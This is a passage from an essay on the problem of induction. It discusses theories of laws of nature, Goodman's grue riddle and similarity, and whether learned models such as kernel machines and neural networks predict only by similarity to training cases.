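Newton's extrapolation was very successful, but his law is not exactly true. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and in 1915 Einstein accounted for the difference with a theory in which the inverse-square law is only an approximation. So the law that Kant's procedure classed as strictly universal has exceptions. Friedman has since defended a version of Kant's view in which the basic principles change in scientific revolutions. This version fits the history much better, but if the principles can change, they can't guarantee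 that a regularity will continue to hold.

### Laws as relations between properties

No solid ball of uranium-235 is a mile wide, and presumably no solid ball of gold is either. Even if both generalisations are true of the whole universe, past and future, only the one about uranium looks like a law. A bare sphere of uranium-235 starts a runaway chain reaction once it is about 17 centimetres across, whereas the only obstacle to the ball of gold is that nobody has collected enough gold. Philosophers call the generalisation about uranium lawlike and the one about gold accidental. The difference appears in counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. Someone who had piled up enough gold would have made a mile-wide ball, but a pile of uranium-235 would have blown apart first.

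Counting instances will not reveal this difference, because neither generalisation has any exceptions. Dretske (1977), in *Laws of Nature*, Tooley (1977), in *Nature of Laws*, and Armstrong, in *What Is a Law of Nature?* (1983), explained it by saying that laws are about properties themselves and not only about the things that have them. Armstrong wrote

$$N(F,G)$$

for "being F necessitates being G". If $N$ links F to G, every F is guaranteed to be G. If all Fs merely happen to be G, nothing links the two properties. Armstrong thought that $N$ might have linked different properties from the ones it does, so Hume's snow that burns like fire involves no contradiction in his view either.

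Dretske gave an example in which we can't tell from the record which properties the law connects. It is a law that diamonds have a refractive index of 2.419. Suppose that all diamonds, and nothing else, came from a rock called kimberlite. Then everything from kimberlite would have a refractive index of 2.419, but this would not be a law, because coming from kimberlite doesn't give a stone its refractive index.

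Tooley imagined a world with ten kinds of fundamental particle, and so 55 possible kinds of meeting between two particles. Physicists there have studied 54 of them and found a separate law for each. Particles of the last pair, X and Y, are so placed that they will never meet. It seems reasonable to think that there is still a law about what *would* happen if they did. Nothing that ever happens in that world makes this law true, so Tooley concluded that something about the properties involved must make it true. His argument shows how a law could cover cases that never occur, but it does not show how anyone could know that law. The physicists would have no idea what the missing law is, because the 54 known laws are unrelated to each other.

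### The argument from a law to the next case

Armstrong thought that this view of laws also solves the problem of induction. Laurence BonJour and John Foster gave related arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on induction sets out the idea common to all three.

1. Every F that anyone has observed has been a G.
2. This regularity needs an explanation.
3. The best explanation is a law, $N(F,G)$, that holds at all times.
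4. It is rational to believe the best explanation.
5. If that law holds, then every F is a G, observed or not.
6. So the next F will be a G.

In this argument, we infer a law that explains the past cases, then deduce the next case from that law. Its appeal is that no step moves directly from past cases to future ones.

A comparison with coin tossing supports premise 2, that a regularity needs an explanation. If a coin lands heads twenty times in a row, most people stop believing that it is fair, because a fair coin does this only about once in a million attempts. A regularity in nature with millions of instances looks like a much greater coincidence. But the coin's probability is calculated from a hypothesis about how fair coins behave. Someone who thinks that there are no necessary connections has no corresponding hypothesis about nature as a whole, and so cannot calculate how surprising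 its regularity is.

In *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction*, Beebee (2011) also points out that people who reject necessary connections can still explain most regularities in the ordinary way. For example, the size of emus' wings and some facts about aerodynamics explain why emus don't fly. They have to say that things just are that way only for regularities that no deeper regularity explains. They may find this unsatisfying and still have no reason to think it false.

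Armstrong had a good argument that a bare regularity cannot explain the cases we have observed (part of premise 3). "All Fs are Gs" means that the observed Fs are Gs and the unobserved ones are too. That the observed Fs are Gs is what we wanted to explain, and adding that the unobserved ones are Gs doesn't help, just as the fact that tomorrow's bread will nourish doesn't explain why yesterday's did. If anything explains the regularity, it must be something other than the regularity itself.

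Armstrong defended premise 4, the rule that we should believe the best explanation, by asking, "If that is not rational, what is?" The philosopher Bas van Fraassen replied that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be the best of a bad lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article adds that if inference to the best explanation is only induction under a different description, using it to justify induction is circular.

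Van Fraassen's best-known objection, from *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), concerns the step from the law to the regularity (premise 5). $N$ is a relation between two properties, and it is unclear why such a relation should guarantee anything about the things that have those properties. Armstrong called the relation "necessitation", but David Lewis remarked that the name doesn't enable it to necessitate anything, any more than being called Armstrong gives a man mighty biceps. Van Fraassen added that we also need to know which relation $N$ is, and that solving either problem makes the other harder. If we define $N$ as whatever relation guarantees the regularity, the guarantee holds by definition, but perhaps no relation fits the definition. If we identify $N$ in some other way, we need an argument that it guarantees the regularity.

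Armstrong's answer was that $N$ is causation, which we already know from single cases, such as feeling something press against our body. In a law, one *type* of state causes another type, and he thought it followed that each instance of the first causes an instance of the second. Jonathan Schaffer (2016) proposed more simply that a theory can include the axiom that whatever is a law holds in every case, just as other theories have axioms about their basic notions. This seems fine as logic, but an axiom about what laws do if they exist gives no reason to think that they exist.

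Armstrong's own treatment of exceptions creates another difficulty. He recognised that in some laws, which he called "oaken", a further factor H can stop an F from being a G. Nothing can interfere with "iron" laws, but he insisted that the relation $N$ is the same in both. So $N(F,G)$ alone does not entail that the next F will be a G. We also have to know that no H is present, which is usually what is in doubt for a new kind of case.

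### Whether the necessity might run out

Beebee grants nearly all of this for the sake of argument and attacks the claim that the best explanation is a law that holds at *all* times. She compares two hypotheses:

- T: F and G are necessarily connected at all times.
- SF: F and G have been necessarily connected so far.

We have observed only that the Fs *up to now* have been Gs. SF explains this just as well as T does, but it doesn't entail anything about the next F. To get from SF to T we would need induction, which is what the argument was meant to justify.

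Beebee offers several ways to make sense of a necessity that holds only for a time, which one might object is not a necessity at all. She imagines a God who glues F and G together and removes the glue after a few billion years. Armstrong thought the gluing was contingent in the first place, so it is hard to see why he should rule this out. If someone insists that a relation that can lapse isn't a "necessity", Beebee is happy to call it something else, since it would explain the past equally well. Armstrong himself had allowed for "cosmic epochs" with different laws, and an oaken law might have a date as its interfering factor.

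Another reply is that T is simpler because it contains no arbitrary date, unlike a law that lapses next Tuesday. Foster similarly argued that such a lapse would be mysterious, since we would want to know what was so special about that Tuesday. Beebee answers that SF contains no date either, because it makes no claim about the future. If you draw a red ball from a bag, "all the balls in the bag are red" is a good explanation of its colour, although it doesn't give their exact shades. She adds that a lapsing law seems more puzzling than a permanent one only because we already expect nature to go on as before, and the sceptic is asking what entitles us to that expectation.

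It is odd to call SF a rival of T, since T is one of the ways in which SF could be true. The dispute is really about how much of our confidence in SF should go to T. Suppose someone starts out giving a probability of one half to a timeless law and spreads the other half evenly over 1,000 possible days on which the law might fail. If the law survives 900 days, the probability that it is timeless rises to

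$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5\times\frac{100}{1000}} \approx 0.91$$

Suppose someone else gives the timeless law no probability and divides all of it evenly over the same 1,000 days. After 900 days this person puts the chance of failure on the next day at 1 in 100, up from 1 in 1,000 at the start, and after 999 days is certain of it. Both people have seen the same evidence, but their conclusions differ because they started from different assumptions, as with Laplace's formula. The argument therefore persuades only people who already gave timeless laws some probability.

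The philosopher Brian Ellis tried to rule out the necessity expiring by locating it in things themselves. An electron, he said, is disposed by its nature to repel other electrons, so anything that stopped repelling them would not be an electron. But we would then need to know whether the next thing that looks like an electron really is one, and Hume asked the same question about bread. The paper *Necessarily the old riddle* also concludes that neither Armstrong's solution nor Ellis's works, partly because of Beebee's objection.

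Beebee seems right that this argument should not persuade a sceptic. Someone who already trusts induction may still reasonably believe in necessary laws because they explain the order in nature. But that person's belief in the laws depends on their trust in induction, so the laws are not a further ground for that trust.

### Lewis's laws without necessity

Lewis thought that there can be laws of nature without necessary connections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature*, his account and Armstrong's are two influential answers to the question of what a law is. For Lewis, laws are the generalisations that belong to the best system, which is the set of true statements that summarises everything that ever happens with the best balance of simplicity and information. A complete list of the planets' positions at every moment would be very informative but far too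 long, while "Planets move" is short but gives almost no information. Newton's equations, together with the planets' masses and starting positions, are short and let us work out nearly the whole list.

Lewis's account classifies the gold and uranium examples correctly. The limit on uranium follows from nuclear physics, which any good summary would include because it covers so much. The limit on gold doesn't follow from anything in the summary, and adding it would make the summary longer for little gain. Lewis can also explain why laws support counterfactuals. To decide what would have happened if someone had piled up uranium, he considers the possible situations where someone does and selects those most like the actual world. Agreement with our laws counts heavily towards likeness.

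A common objection to Lewis is that a summary can't explain what it summarises. If the uranium limit is a law partly because no pile of uranium ever exceeds it, then citing the law seems a poor explanation of why this pile didn't. Lewis's defenders answer that scientists often explain an event by fitting it into a wider pattern, as with the emu. Tooley's particles are another problem for Lewis. X and Y never meet, and the other 54 laws have no bearing on them, so the best summary contains nothing about such a meeting. Lewis would have to say that no law covers it, which many people find hard to accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* is probably right that taking either side means giving up some strong belief about the world.

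Lewis's laws do not justify induction, because the summary covers the future as well as the past. Whether "all Fs are Gs" is a law today depends partly on whether next year's Fs are Gs, so knowing that it is a law would require already knowing something about next year. Armstrong's laws don't depend on next year's events, but if Beebee is right, anyone trying to find out whether one of them holds faces the same uncertainty.

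### What each account would require of a predictor

Leibniz's account implies a demanding test of whether a person, an animal or a machine predicts in one of these ways. The predictor should forecast an exception before meeting one, and should correctly identify where the exception will occur, as the astronomer does for the polar night on Nova Zembla. Becoming less confident as cases become less familiar isn't enough. A bird that avoids every strange heap of grain will avoid the net, but it will miss many safe meals because it has no idea why some heaps are dangerous.

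Kant's account requires the predictor to separate changes in the world from changes in its own view. If it sees the parts of a house in a new order, it should conclude that the house is the same as before. If it sees the ship's positions in the reverse order, it should conclude that the ship has sailed upstream. And if a stone stays cold in the sun, it should look for a further cause, such as a cold wind, instead of just expecting a little less warmth from sunlit stones in general. Hume described this last contrast too: a peasant explains a stopped watch by saying that it often goes wrong, while a watchmaker looks for the grain of dust in the works. But Hume thought that the watchmaker had learned from experience that such failures have hidden causes. Watching the watchmaker search would not show whether Hume or Kant was right about where the principle came from.

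For Dretske, Tooley and Armstrong, a predictor should distinguish the properties that a law connects from those that merely accompany them. In 1954 researchers at General Electric made diamonds in a press. A predictor trained only on diamonds from kimberlite, and relying on their origin, would have had no basis for predicting that the new ones had a refractive index of 2.419. One that relied on crystal structure would have predicted it correctly. Lewis would apply the same test, because his best summary includes the generalisation about crystal structure but not the one about kimberlite. A causal model is one way to represent such differences, since it specifies what happens when someone sets a variable from outside.

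No test of this kind could show that a predictor had detected necessity as opposed to exceptionless regularity. Suppose exactly the same things happen for all time in two worlds, but $N$ links the properties in one, while in the other the regularities just hold. A predictor would receive the same evidence in both worlds, make the same predictions, and be right or wrong in the same cases. Counterfactual questions don't help, because once someone performs the experiment a question describes, the result is an actual event and occurs in both worlds. The only questions left are those like Tooley's, about particles that never meet, and nobody can check the answers.

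A predictor's behaviour can show whether it treats a generalisation as lawlike or as accidental. Someone could ask it what would happen if a person tried to assemble a mile-wide ball of gold, and then ask the same about uranium-235. Past cases contain no such ball of either metal, so a predictor that relied only on that record would predict that both attempts would fail. If it predicts instead that the gold ball would be possible and the uranium would explode, it is using something besides the lack of past examples. This holds whether Armstrong or Lewis is right about what laws are.

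## What counts as similar

Hume's account of custom depends on how much past cases resemble the new one, but he never explained how to measure the resemblance. Nelson Goodman argued that this is the hard part, because "similar cases behave similarly" rules out no prediction until someone decides which cases count as similar.

### Grue emeralds

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman made up the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a set date, say 1 January 2040, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are supported by the same instances, but they give different predictions for an emerald that a miner first digs up in 2041. Someone who expects it to be grue like all the others, and therefore blue, is following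 custom just as faithfully as someone who expects it to be green.

Most people first think "grue" is a trick because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words you start with. He introduced "bleen" for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define our "green" as "grue if examined before 2040, and otherwise bleen". His own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, since people have used it in many successful predictions and have never used "grue" in any. This accurately describes how we make predictions, but it doesn't explain why predictions about emeralds should come true when they use the more entrenched word.

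A function that reports the wrong animal whenever a photograph's corner pixel is yellow is a grue-like rule. Lauc (2020), in *Machine Learning and the Philosophical Problems of Induction*, argues that the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory are a formal version of Goodman's riddle.

### Goodman's strictures and the ugly duckling

Goodman widened the attack in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970). He argued that the future will certainly be like the past in some way, and that the only doubt is in what way. Suppose a physicist measures the pressure and volume of a material several times and the points fall on a straight line. A prediction on that line resembles the earlier points because one straight line passes through them all, but a prediction far above the line also resembles them, because it lies with them on some curve. Goodman concluded that similarity can't guide our inductions,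 and that our inductions may instead determine what we count as similar.

He made the same point about repeating an experiment. Whether two trials count as the same experiment depends on a theory of what matters. This affects Hume's explanation of how we learn from a single experiment, because we must already know which circumstances have to be alike. The chemist who measures one melting point needs some chemistry to know that a second sample must be equally pure but can sit in a different-coloured dish.

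Goodman's seventh stricture is against measuring similarity by the number of properties that two things share. Take two swans, A and B, and a duckling, U, and treat a property as the group of things that have it. Three birds form seven groups. The two swans share membership of {A, B} and {A, B, U}, while swan A and the duckling share {A, U} and {A, B, U}. Every pair shares exactly two properties. In general, among $n$ things, any two share

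$$2^{n-2} \text{ properties out of } 2^n-1.$$

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a similar result in the 1960s for properties formed by combining features from a list with "and", "or" and "not". He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that the duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

If we reject belonging to {A, U} as not a real property and count only a short list of features, the choice of list decides which things are more similar. If the list is "white" and "large", a large white bird differs from a large grey one in one feature and from a small grey one in two. We can replace "large" with "matched", where a bird is matched if it is both white and large or neither. The new list carries the same information, but the large white bird now differs from the small grey one in one feature and from the large grey one in two. Watanabe concluded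 that some properties must get more weight than others, and that logic doesn't determine those weights.

Goodman thought that how much each feature counts towards similarity depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, a passer-by notices a suitcase's shape and colour, the pilot cares about its weight, and its owner cares where it is going. Once we say in what respect two suitcases are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing, because "similar in that both weigh 20 kilos" just means that both weigh 20 kilos.

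W. V. Quine offered an answer to the grue riddle a year before the *Strictures*, in *Natural Kinds* (1969). He held that people are born with a sense of similarity that groups green things together and not grue ones, so they don't pick their features freely. He argued that natural selection explains why this sense suits the world, since creatures whose inductions were always wrong would have tended to die before reproducing. Science then improves on this sense. For example, a marsupial mouse looks like an ordinary mouse, but zoologists class it with the kangaroo. Quine knew that evolutionary biology itself depends on induction, but he didn't see this as a problem because he wasn't trying to justify science from outside it.

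This convincingly explains where our measure of similarity comes from but, like Hume's own appeal to survival, it can't show that the measure will keep working. A creature born to sort things into grue and bleen, with the switch in 2040, would have survived until now exactly as well as we have. Similarly, a learned model's measure comes from its designers, its training method and its data, and knowing this doesn't show that the measure will keep working.

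### Nearest neighbours and kernel machines

To test the thesis that learned models go only by similarity, we need an exact statement of it. The simplest version is nearest-neighbour prediction. The model stores all its training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, finds the stored input at the smallest distance $d$ from the new input $x$, and copies its output:

$$\hat y(x) = y_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i d(x,x_i)$$

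If the training examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), a nearest-neighbour model predicts 4 for the input 100, because 2 is the closest stored input.

A kernel machine is a smoother version, which uses all the examples at once. Its prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs:

$$\hat y(x) = \sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i) + b$$

Here $K$, the kernel, measures similarity, and training sets the weights $a_i$ and the constant $b$. A common choice is a bell curve that is highest when the two inputs are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. With that kernel, the machine behaves in a way close to what Hume described. The input 100 has practically no similarity to 1 or 2, so the machine outputs $b$.

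But other kernels behave very differently. Let $K(x,x')$ be the product $xx'$, which is also a standard choice. Training on the same two examples, starting from zero, gives $a_1 = 0.4$, $a_2 = 0.8$ and $b = 0$, so the prediction is $0.4x + 1.6x = 2x$. For the input 100 it is 200. This model is a weighted sum of similarities to two past cases, but it also follows a clear rule, which is to double the input. This is possible because the kernel doesn't measure closeness. The "similarity" of 2 to itself is 4, while that of 100 to 2 is 200. So showing that a model has the kernel form doesn't show that it relies on the closest past cases.

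### Domingos's theorem

Domingos (2020) argued in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that nearly all modern networks have this form. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, changes the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error on the training examples. In the argument below, $f_w(x)$ is the network's output on input $x$ when its weights are $w$.

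1. In each step, training example $i$ pushes the weights along the gradient $\nabla_w f_w(x_i)$, the list of how sensitive the output for $x_i$ is to each weight. The size of the push depends on $L'_i$, the rate at which the error changes with that output.
2. The change in the weights also alters the output for every other input $x$, by an amount that depends on $\nabla_w f_w(x)$.
3. So the effect of example $i$ on the prediction for $x$ is proportional to the tangent kernel, which is large when both outputs are sensitive to the same weights in the same direction:

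$$K_t(x,x_i) = \nabla_w f_w(x)\cdot\nabla_w f_w(x_i)$$

4. The final prediction is the untrained network's output $f_0(x)$ plus the sum of all these effects over the whole of training:

$$f(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_i \int L'_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt$$

Domingos adds up the tangent kernel over training, calls the total the path kernel, and rewrites the last line as a sum of path kernels with coefficients $a_i$. The result requires that the output vary smoothly with the weights, that the error be a sum over examples, and that the steps be infinitely small. He extends it to training on random batches of examples and leaves open whether it holds for other variants of gradient descent.

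He concluded from it that deep networks memorise the training data and use it directly for prediction through a similarity function. This would help explain why their performance can drop quickly as an input moves away from the nearest training case. If he is right, the thesis is true of almost every network in use.

### What the theorem leaves open

Domingos notes that his coefficients $a_i$ depend on the new input $x$, unlike those of an ordinary kernel machine. If the coefficients may vary freely with $x$, anyone can write almost any function as a kernel machine with a single training example, by choosing $a_1(x)$ so that the sum equals the function's value at $x$. In Domingos's theorem, training fixes the coefficients, so the content of the theorem lies in the formula for them in step 4. That formula describes how the examples shaped the network, but it doesn't restrict which functions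 the network can end up computing.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, show that the formula holds exactly for linear regression, even with training steps of ordinary size. The theorem therefore covers models that extrapolate perfectly to any distance, such as one that doubles its input. Domingos points out that inputs far apart on the number line can be close in his sense, as all the peaks of a sine wave are, so the theorem can't imply that predictions get worse with ordinary distance.

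Real training also departs from the conditions. Courtois and colleagues derive an error term of order $\sum_k \eta_k^2$ for steps of finite size $\eta_k$. In one of their experiments, with 10,000 steps of size 0.01, that sum is 1, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee that the approximation is good. They also could not derive a version for Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent.

They still side largely with Domingos, because of an experiment on filling in shapes. They trained a U-Net, a type of image network that works at several scales, on 10,000 shapes to colour in the inside of an outline. A simple rule can do this by going along each row of pixels and switching between outside and inside at every crossing of the outline. The network had clearly not learned this rule, because its output overlapped with the right answer by 99.80% on new shapes of the same kind but by 51% on a much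 more convoluted shape. But they trained it with a relative of the Adam optimiser, so its failure is weak evidence for a theorem that nobody has extended to that method.

Their one-dimensional version gave a different result. They designed a small network whose structure can express the rule exactly, and trained it on 10,000 rows of 128 pixels, each with 10 marks. Versions with less than four times the minimum width never found the rule unless their weights started very close to the solution. A wider version found it without such a start, and on 100,000 rows with 20 marks its error was about one in ten million. It had learned the rule from fewer than one in a billion of the possible 10-mark rows. However, enlarging one of the filters stopped the network from finding the solution. Courtois and colleagues take this fragility as support for Domingos. It does show that examples alone don't guarantee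 that a network will learn a rule, but this network did learn one, which counts against the claim that networks can rely only on similarity.

### Three ways to fix the measure

The thesis says something quite different depending on when someone fixes the measure of closeness.

The strictest version defines similarity on the raw inputs before training starts, for instance as the number of pixels in which two images differ. Courtois and colleagues give a small counterexample. Their inputs were rows of 64 pixels with two marks, and the network had to report whether the middle pixel lay between the marks. For a row with marks at 10 and 40, the answer is yes. The rows with marks at 10 and 20 and at 10 and 50 are equally close to it, since each shares one mark with it, but the answer is no for the first and yes for the second. The number of differing pixels is therefore a poor guide to the answer.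 Yet a network trained on 1,024 of the 2,016 possible rows answered correctly on all 2,016. The untrained rows came from the same small set as the trained ones, so this isn't extrapolation in any strong sense, but if raw closeness can't explain the answers even there, it is unlikely to fully explain answers on inputs further from the training data.

In a more plausible version, training shapes the measure of similarity, which is then fixed before anyone tests the model. The best-known account of how training might do this is the philosopher Cameron Buckner's. *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) describes image networks in which one layer detects a pattern, such as an edge, at every position, and the next keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, so that a slightly shifted edge gives the same result. Many such layers produce a representation that changes little with an object's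 position, angle or size. Buckner calls this transformational abstraction and thinks it shows how a mind could get the general idea of a triangle from particular triangles, which John Locke had struggled to explain.

Domingos's reading of his theorem conflicts with Buckner's view. He doubts that networks discover new representations, because the features in his kernel are gradients of a function that the designer chose in advance. But these gradients depend on the weights, so the features change as training changes the weights. In the limit of infinitely wide networks, with suitable scaling, training doesn't change the tangent kernel, and Domingos's description fits much better.

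The abstractions a model learns may not extend far beyond its training data. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained an image network to recognise tumours in lymph-node tissue from three hospitals. Given one tumour image and one normal image from those hospitals, the network scored the tumour higher about 99.8% of the time. For a hospital that stained its tissue differently, the figure was 75.4%, but it rose to 98.4% when the researchers converted all the images to a common stain. The network had not learned to ignore stain differences beyond those in its training images, so people had to remove them.

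The loosest version chooses the measure afterwards, to fit whatever the model predicted. This can always be done, which makes the thesis empty. For any function $f$ that is not zero at some training input $x_1$, define the kernel

$$K(x,x') = f(x)\,f(x')$$

and $f$ becomes a kernel machine with one term, since $f(x) = K(x,x_1)/f(x_1)$. A pocket calculator would qualify.

### Inside and outside the training data

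People often state the thesis as a claim that networks only interpolate, meaning that they work only between their training points. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun took this literally and counted a new input as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, the set of all their weighted averages. For points on a flat sheet, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

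With many dimensions, almost nothing new falls inside. Suppose that a developer has 10,000 training photographs of 100 by 100 pixels in three colours, or 30,000 numbers each. To lie in the hull, a new photograph must at least have each of its numbers within the range already seen. If the numbers were independent, the probability of that would be

$$\left(\frac{9999}{10001}\right)^{30000} \approx 0.0025.$$

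Real pixels are not independent, but Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun found the same pattern in real image collections. They argued that interpolation almost never happens in data with more than about 100 dimensions and is also rare in the representations of trained networks. Networks still do well on ordinary test images, so their success can't depend on interpolation in this sense.

This doesn't refute the thesis, which depends on an input's distance to the nearest training cases, not on whether it lies inside the convex hull. A photograph can lie outside the hull and still be very close to one in the training set. An input can also lie inside the hull and be far from every training case, like the centre of a ring of points.

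### One sine wave, two representations

Aguilar and colleagues give an example in which the result depends almost entirely on the choice of representation. They trained a network with five hidden layers to predict $\sin(x)$ from $x$ on inputs between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, which is one full wave. Then they tested it on the next wave, from $\pi$ to $3\pi$. They measured error as the average size of its mistakes divided by the average size of the true values, so a model that always output zero would have an error of 100%.

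The network's error was 0.3% on the training range and 155.9% on the next wave, where always answering zero would have been more accurate. The same kind of network, trained on the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ instead of $x$, had an error of 0.3% on both ranges.

The pair gives the position of a point on a circle, and the point returns to the same place whenever $x$ grows by $2\pi$. Take the test input 5. The closest training input on the number line is $\pi$, where the sine is 0, but the true answer is −0.96. On the circle, 5 lands on exactly the same point as −1.28, which is inside the training range and has the right answer. All the test inputs land on parts of the circle that the training inputs already cover, so extrapolation along the line becomes interpolation around the circle. (By the convex-hull definition it is still extrapolation, oddly enough, because no point on a circle is a weighted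 average of other points on it. But with 200 evenly spaced training points, no test point is more than about 0.0001 outside the hull.)

The example is a little too easy, since one of the two new inputs is the answer and the network only has to copy it. Aguilar and colleagues also tried a harder target, $\sin(x)\cos(2x)$, with the sines and cosines of $x$ and $2x$ as inputs. Linear regression on these inputs can't express the target, and its error was about 82% outside the training range. A network, which can learn to multiply its inputs, reduced the error to 2.5%. The network had to learn the target's shape within one period, but because its inputs were periodic, whatever it learned was guaranteed to repeat.

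Nothing in the training data required the function to repeat. Consider the ninth-degree polynomial

$$x - \frac{x^3}{6} + \frac{x^5}{120} - \frac{x^7}{5040} + \frac{x^9}{362880}$$

which approximates the sine near zero. Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ the two curves typically differ by about 0.0016. At $3\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. If the polynomial was the truth, the network with the circular representation has an error of 99.8% on the test range, about as bad as always answering zero. The network trained on raw $x$ does no better, at 100.6%. It follows neither curve, because its output levels off outside the training range.

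| Input to the network | Error on the training range | Error on the next wave if the truth is the sine | Error there if the truth is the polynomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x$ | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| $(\sin x, \cos x)$ | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |

The polynomial has the same role as "grue", but its definition contains no artificial date. It is a smooth, ordinary function, and the edge of the training range doesn't appear in its formula.

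### Why more data from the same window may not help

Aguilar and colleagues prove that noisy data from the training range may be unable to settle which of two such processes is the true one. Suppose that two candidates differ over the range by $\varepsilon$ (the root of the average squared difference), and that each of $n$ measurements has normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Someone uses the measurements to decide which candidate produced them. Whatever method they use, for at least one of the candidates their chance of being right is no more than

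$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of the value in brackets. When that value is near zero, the limit is near one half, which is what a coin toss would achieve.

The proof treats the problem as a choice between two bell curves. The best possible method picks the candidate that makes the measurements more probable. Its success depends on how large the total gap between the candidates is compared with the noise, and that gap grows only with the square root of $n$. For the sine and the polynomial, 1,000 measurements with a noise of 0.1 limit the chance of picking correctly to about 0.60. Raising the limit to 0.95 takes about 42,000 measurements. The limit also applies to cross-validation, the common practice of fitting a model to part of the data and scoring it on the rest, because all the parts come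 from the same range.

The result doesn't apply to the sine experiment itself, which had no noise. With exact data, a single measurement at $x = 3$ would separate the curves, since they differ there by 0.004. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that the ambiguity causes trouble even when noise is low. They used cross-validation within the training range to choose between a circular representation, two polynomial ones and raw $x$ for data from a sine wave. It chose the circular one in 244 of 300 trials and a polynomial one in the other 56. When they instead scored the candidates on a narrow strip just outside the training range, the circular one scored best in all 300 trials.

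### Whether success in the right representation is still similarity

There is a good case that, once the inputs are points on a circle, the network needs only similarity to past cases. A nearest-neighbour model would do just as well. For the input 5, it would find the training case near −1.28 and copy its answer. The measure of closeness was set before the test, so this fits the definition of similarity-based expectation exactly. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, is an example. Aguilar and colleagues describe it as unable to extrapolate beyond the range of its inputs, and its error on the raw numbers was 226.2%. When they gave it the sines and cosines, without changing its weights, the error was 0.1%.

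The opposite answer is that the nearest-neighbour step is only the end of the computation. An earlier step turns 5 into a point on the circle, and it works as well for 5 million as for 5, whatever training cases lie nearby. So the whole process, from $x$ to the prediction, is rule-based. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) take a strong form of this position, claiming that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes a representation with the same structure as the process that generated the data. In one of their examples, a model that recovers the exact rule can determine the answers to 56.3% of the distant test questions from its training data, while methods that judge uncertainty by distance rate those questions as the most uncertain.

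"Only if" is probably too strong. Aguilar and colleagues tested a circular representation whose frequency was wrong by 10%, on periodic functions of several variables. The error outside the training range was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the exact representation and 0.554 for none. A representation with the wrong structure was still considerably better than nothing. (Its error *inside* the training range was slightly lower than that of the exact one, so nobody could have spotted the problem there.)

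The orbits of planets around other stars are better evidence for the rule-based answer than the sine wave is. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of a planet's orbital period is a linear function of the logarithms of its distance from its star and the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to 1,881 planets closer to their stars than half the distance from the earth to the sun, and tested them on 481 planets further out. A network trained on the raw numbers had an error of 79.0%, while linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8%. Unlike the circle, logarithms leave the distant planets outside the range of the training data, so a nearest-neighbour model would predict periods that are too short for them. The regression succeeded because it continued a straight line. A network given the same logarithms still had an error of 60.9%, so the logarithms were not enough without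 a model that extends straight lines.

In both examples, though, people supplied the crucial knowledge that the target was periodic or that the law was linear in logarithms. The thesis is about learned models, so it matters whether training can discover such facts by itself. Aguilar and colleagues tested this with sequences in which the right label depended only on the position within a repeating cycle. When they gave the models the exact period, the average error beyond the training positions was at most about 0.2%. Training did not reliably find the right frequencies without that information, even though the models could express them. The small network that learned to fill in rows of pixels shows that training sometimes does find the rule, at least when the designers choose a structure that suits it.

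If a model builds its own representation, it seems right to count that step as part of its computation. Otherwise, a model could work out a sum in its early layers, match the result to a stored answer in the last one, and still count as using only similarity. Anyone who defends the thesis by appealing to a learned representation therefore has to explain why the model places a distant input where it does. The thesis survives if the model places the input by its resemblance to nearby training inputs, but it is false for that model if the position is calculated the same way at any distance, even if the last step is a comparison with past cases.

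## Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorems

Training data alone never determine what a model will do with an input it hasn't seen. The model's answer also depends on its inductive bias, so anyone who relies on the answer needs some reason to trust the bias. The no-free-lunch theorems show that this reason can't come from mathematics alone. David Wolpert published the best-known versions for learning in the 1990s, but a simple version can be proved just by counting.

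### Nineteen inputs and three observations

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) consider an unknown function $f$ whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. The task is to predict $f(0)$ from the observations $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$.

1. A function of this kind is a list of 19 outputs, one for each input.
2. The observations fix three entries in the list. Each of the other 16 can take any of 19 values, so $19^{16}$ functions fit the data, or about 288 quintillion.
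3. Suppose that $f(0)$ is 7. Then 15 entries remain free, so $19^{15}$ of the fitting functions give 7.
4. The same count works for any other value. Each of the 19 possible answers belongs to exactly $19^{15}$ of the fitting functions, which is one nineteenth of them.

With $n$ inputs, $k$ possible outputs and $m$ observations, $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the observations. For each possible output at a new input, $k^{n-m-1}$ of these functions give that output.

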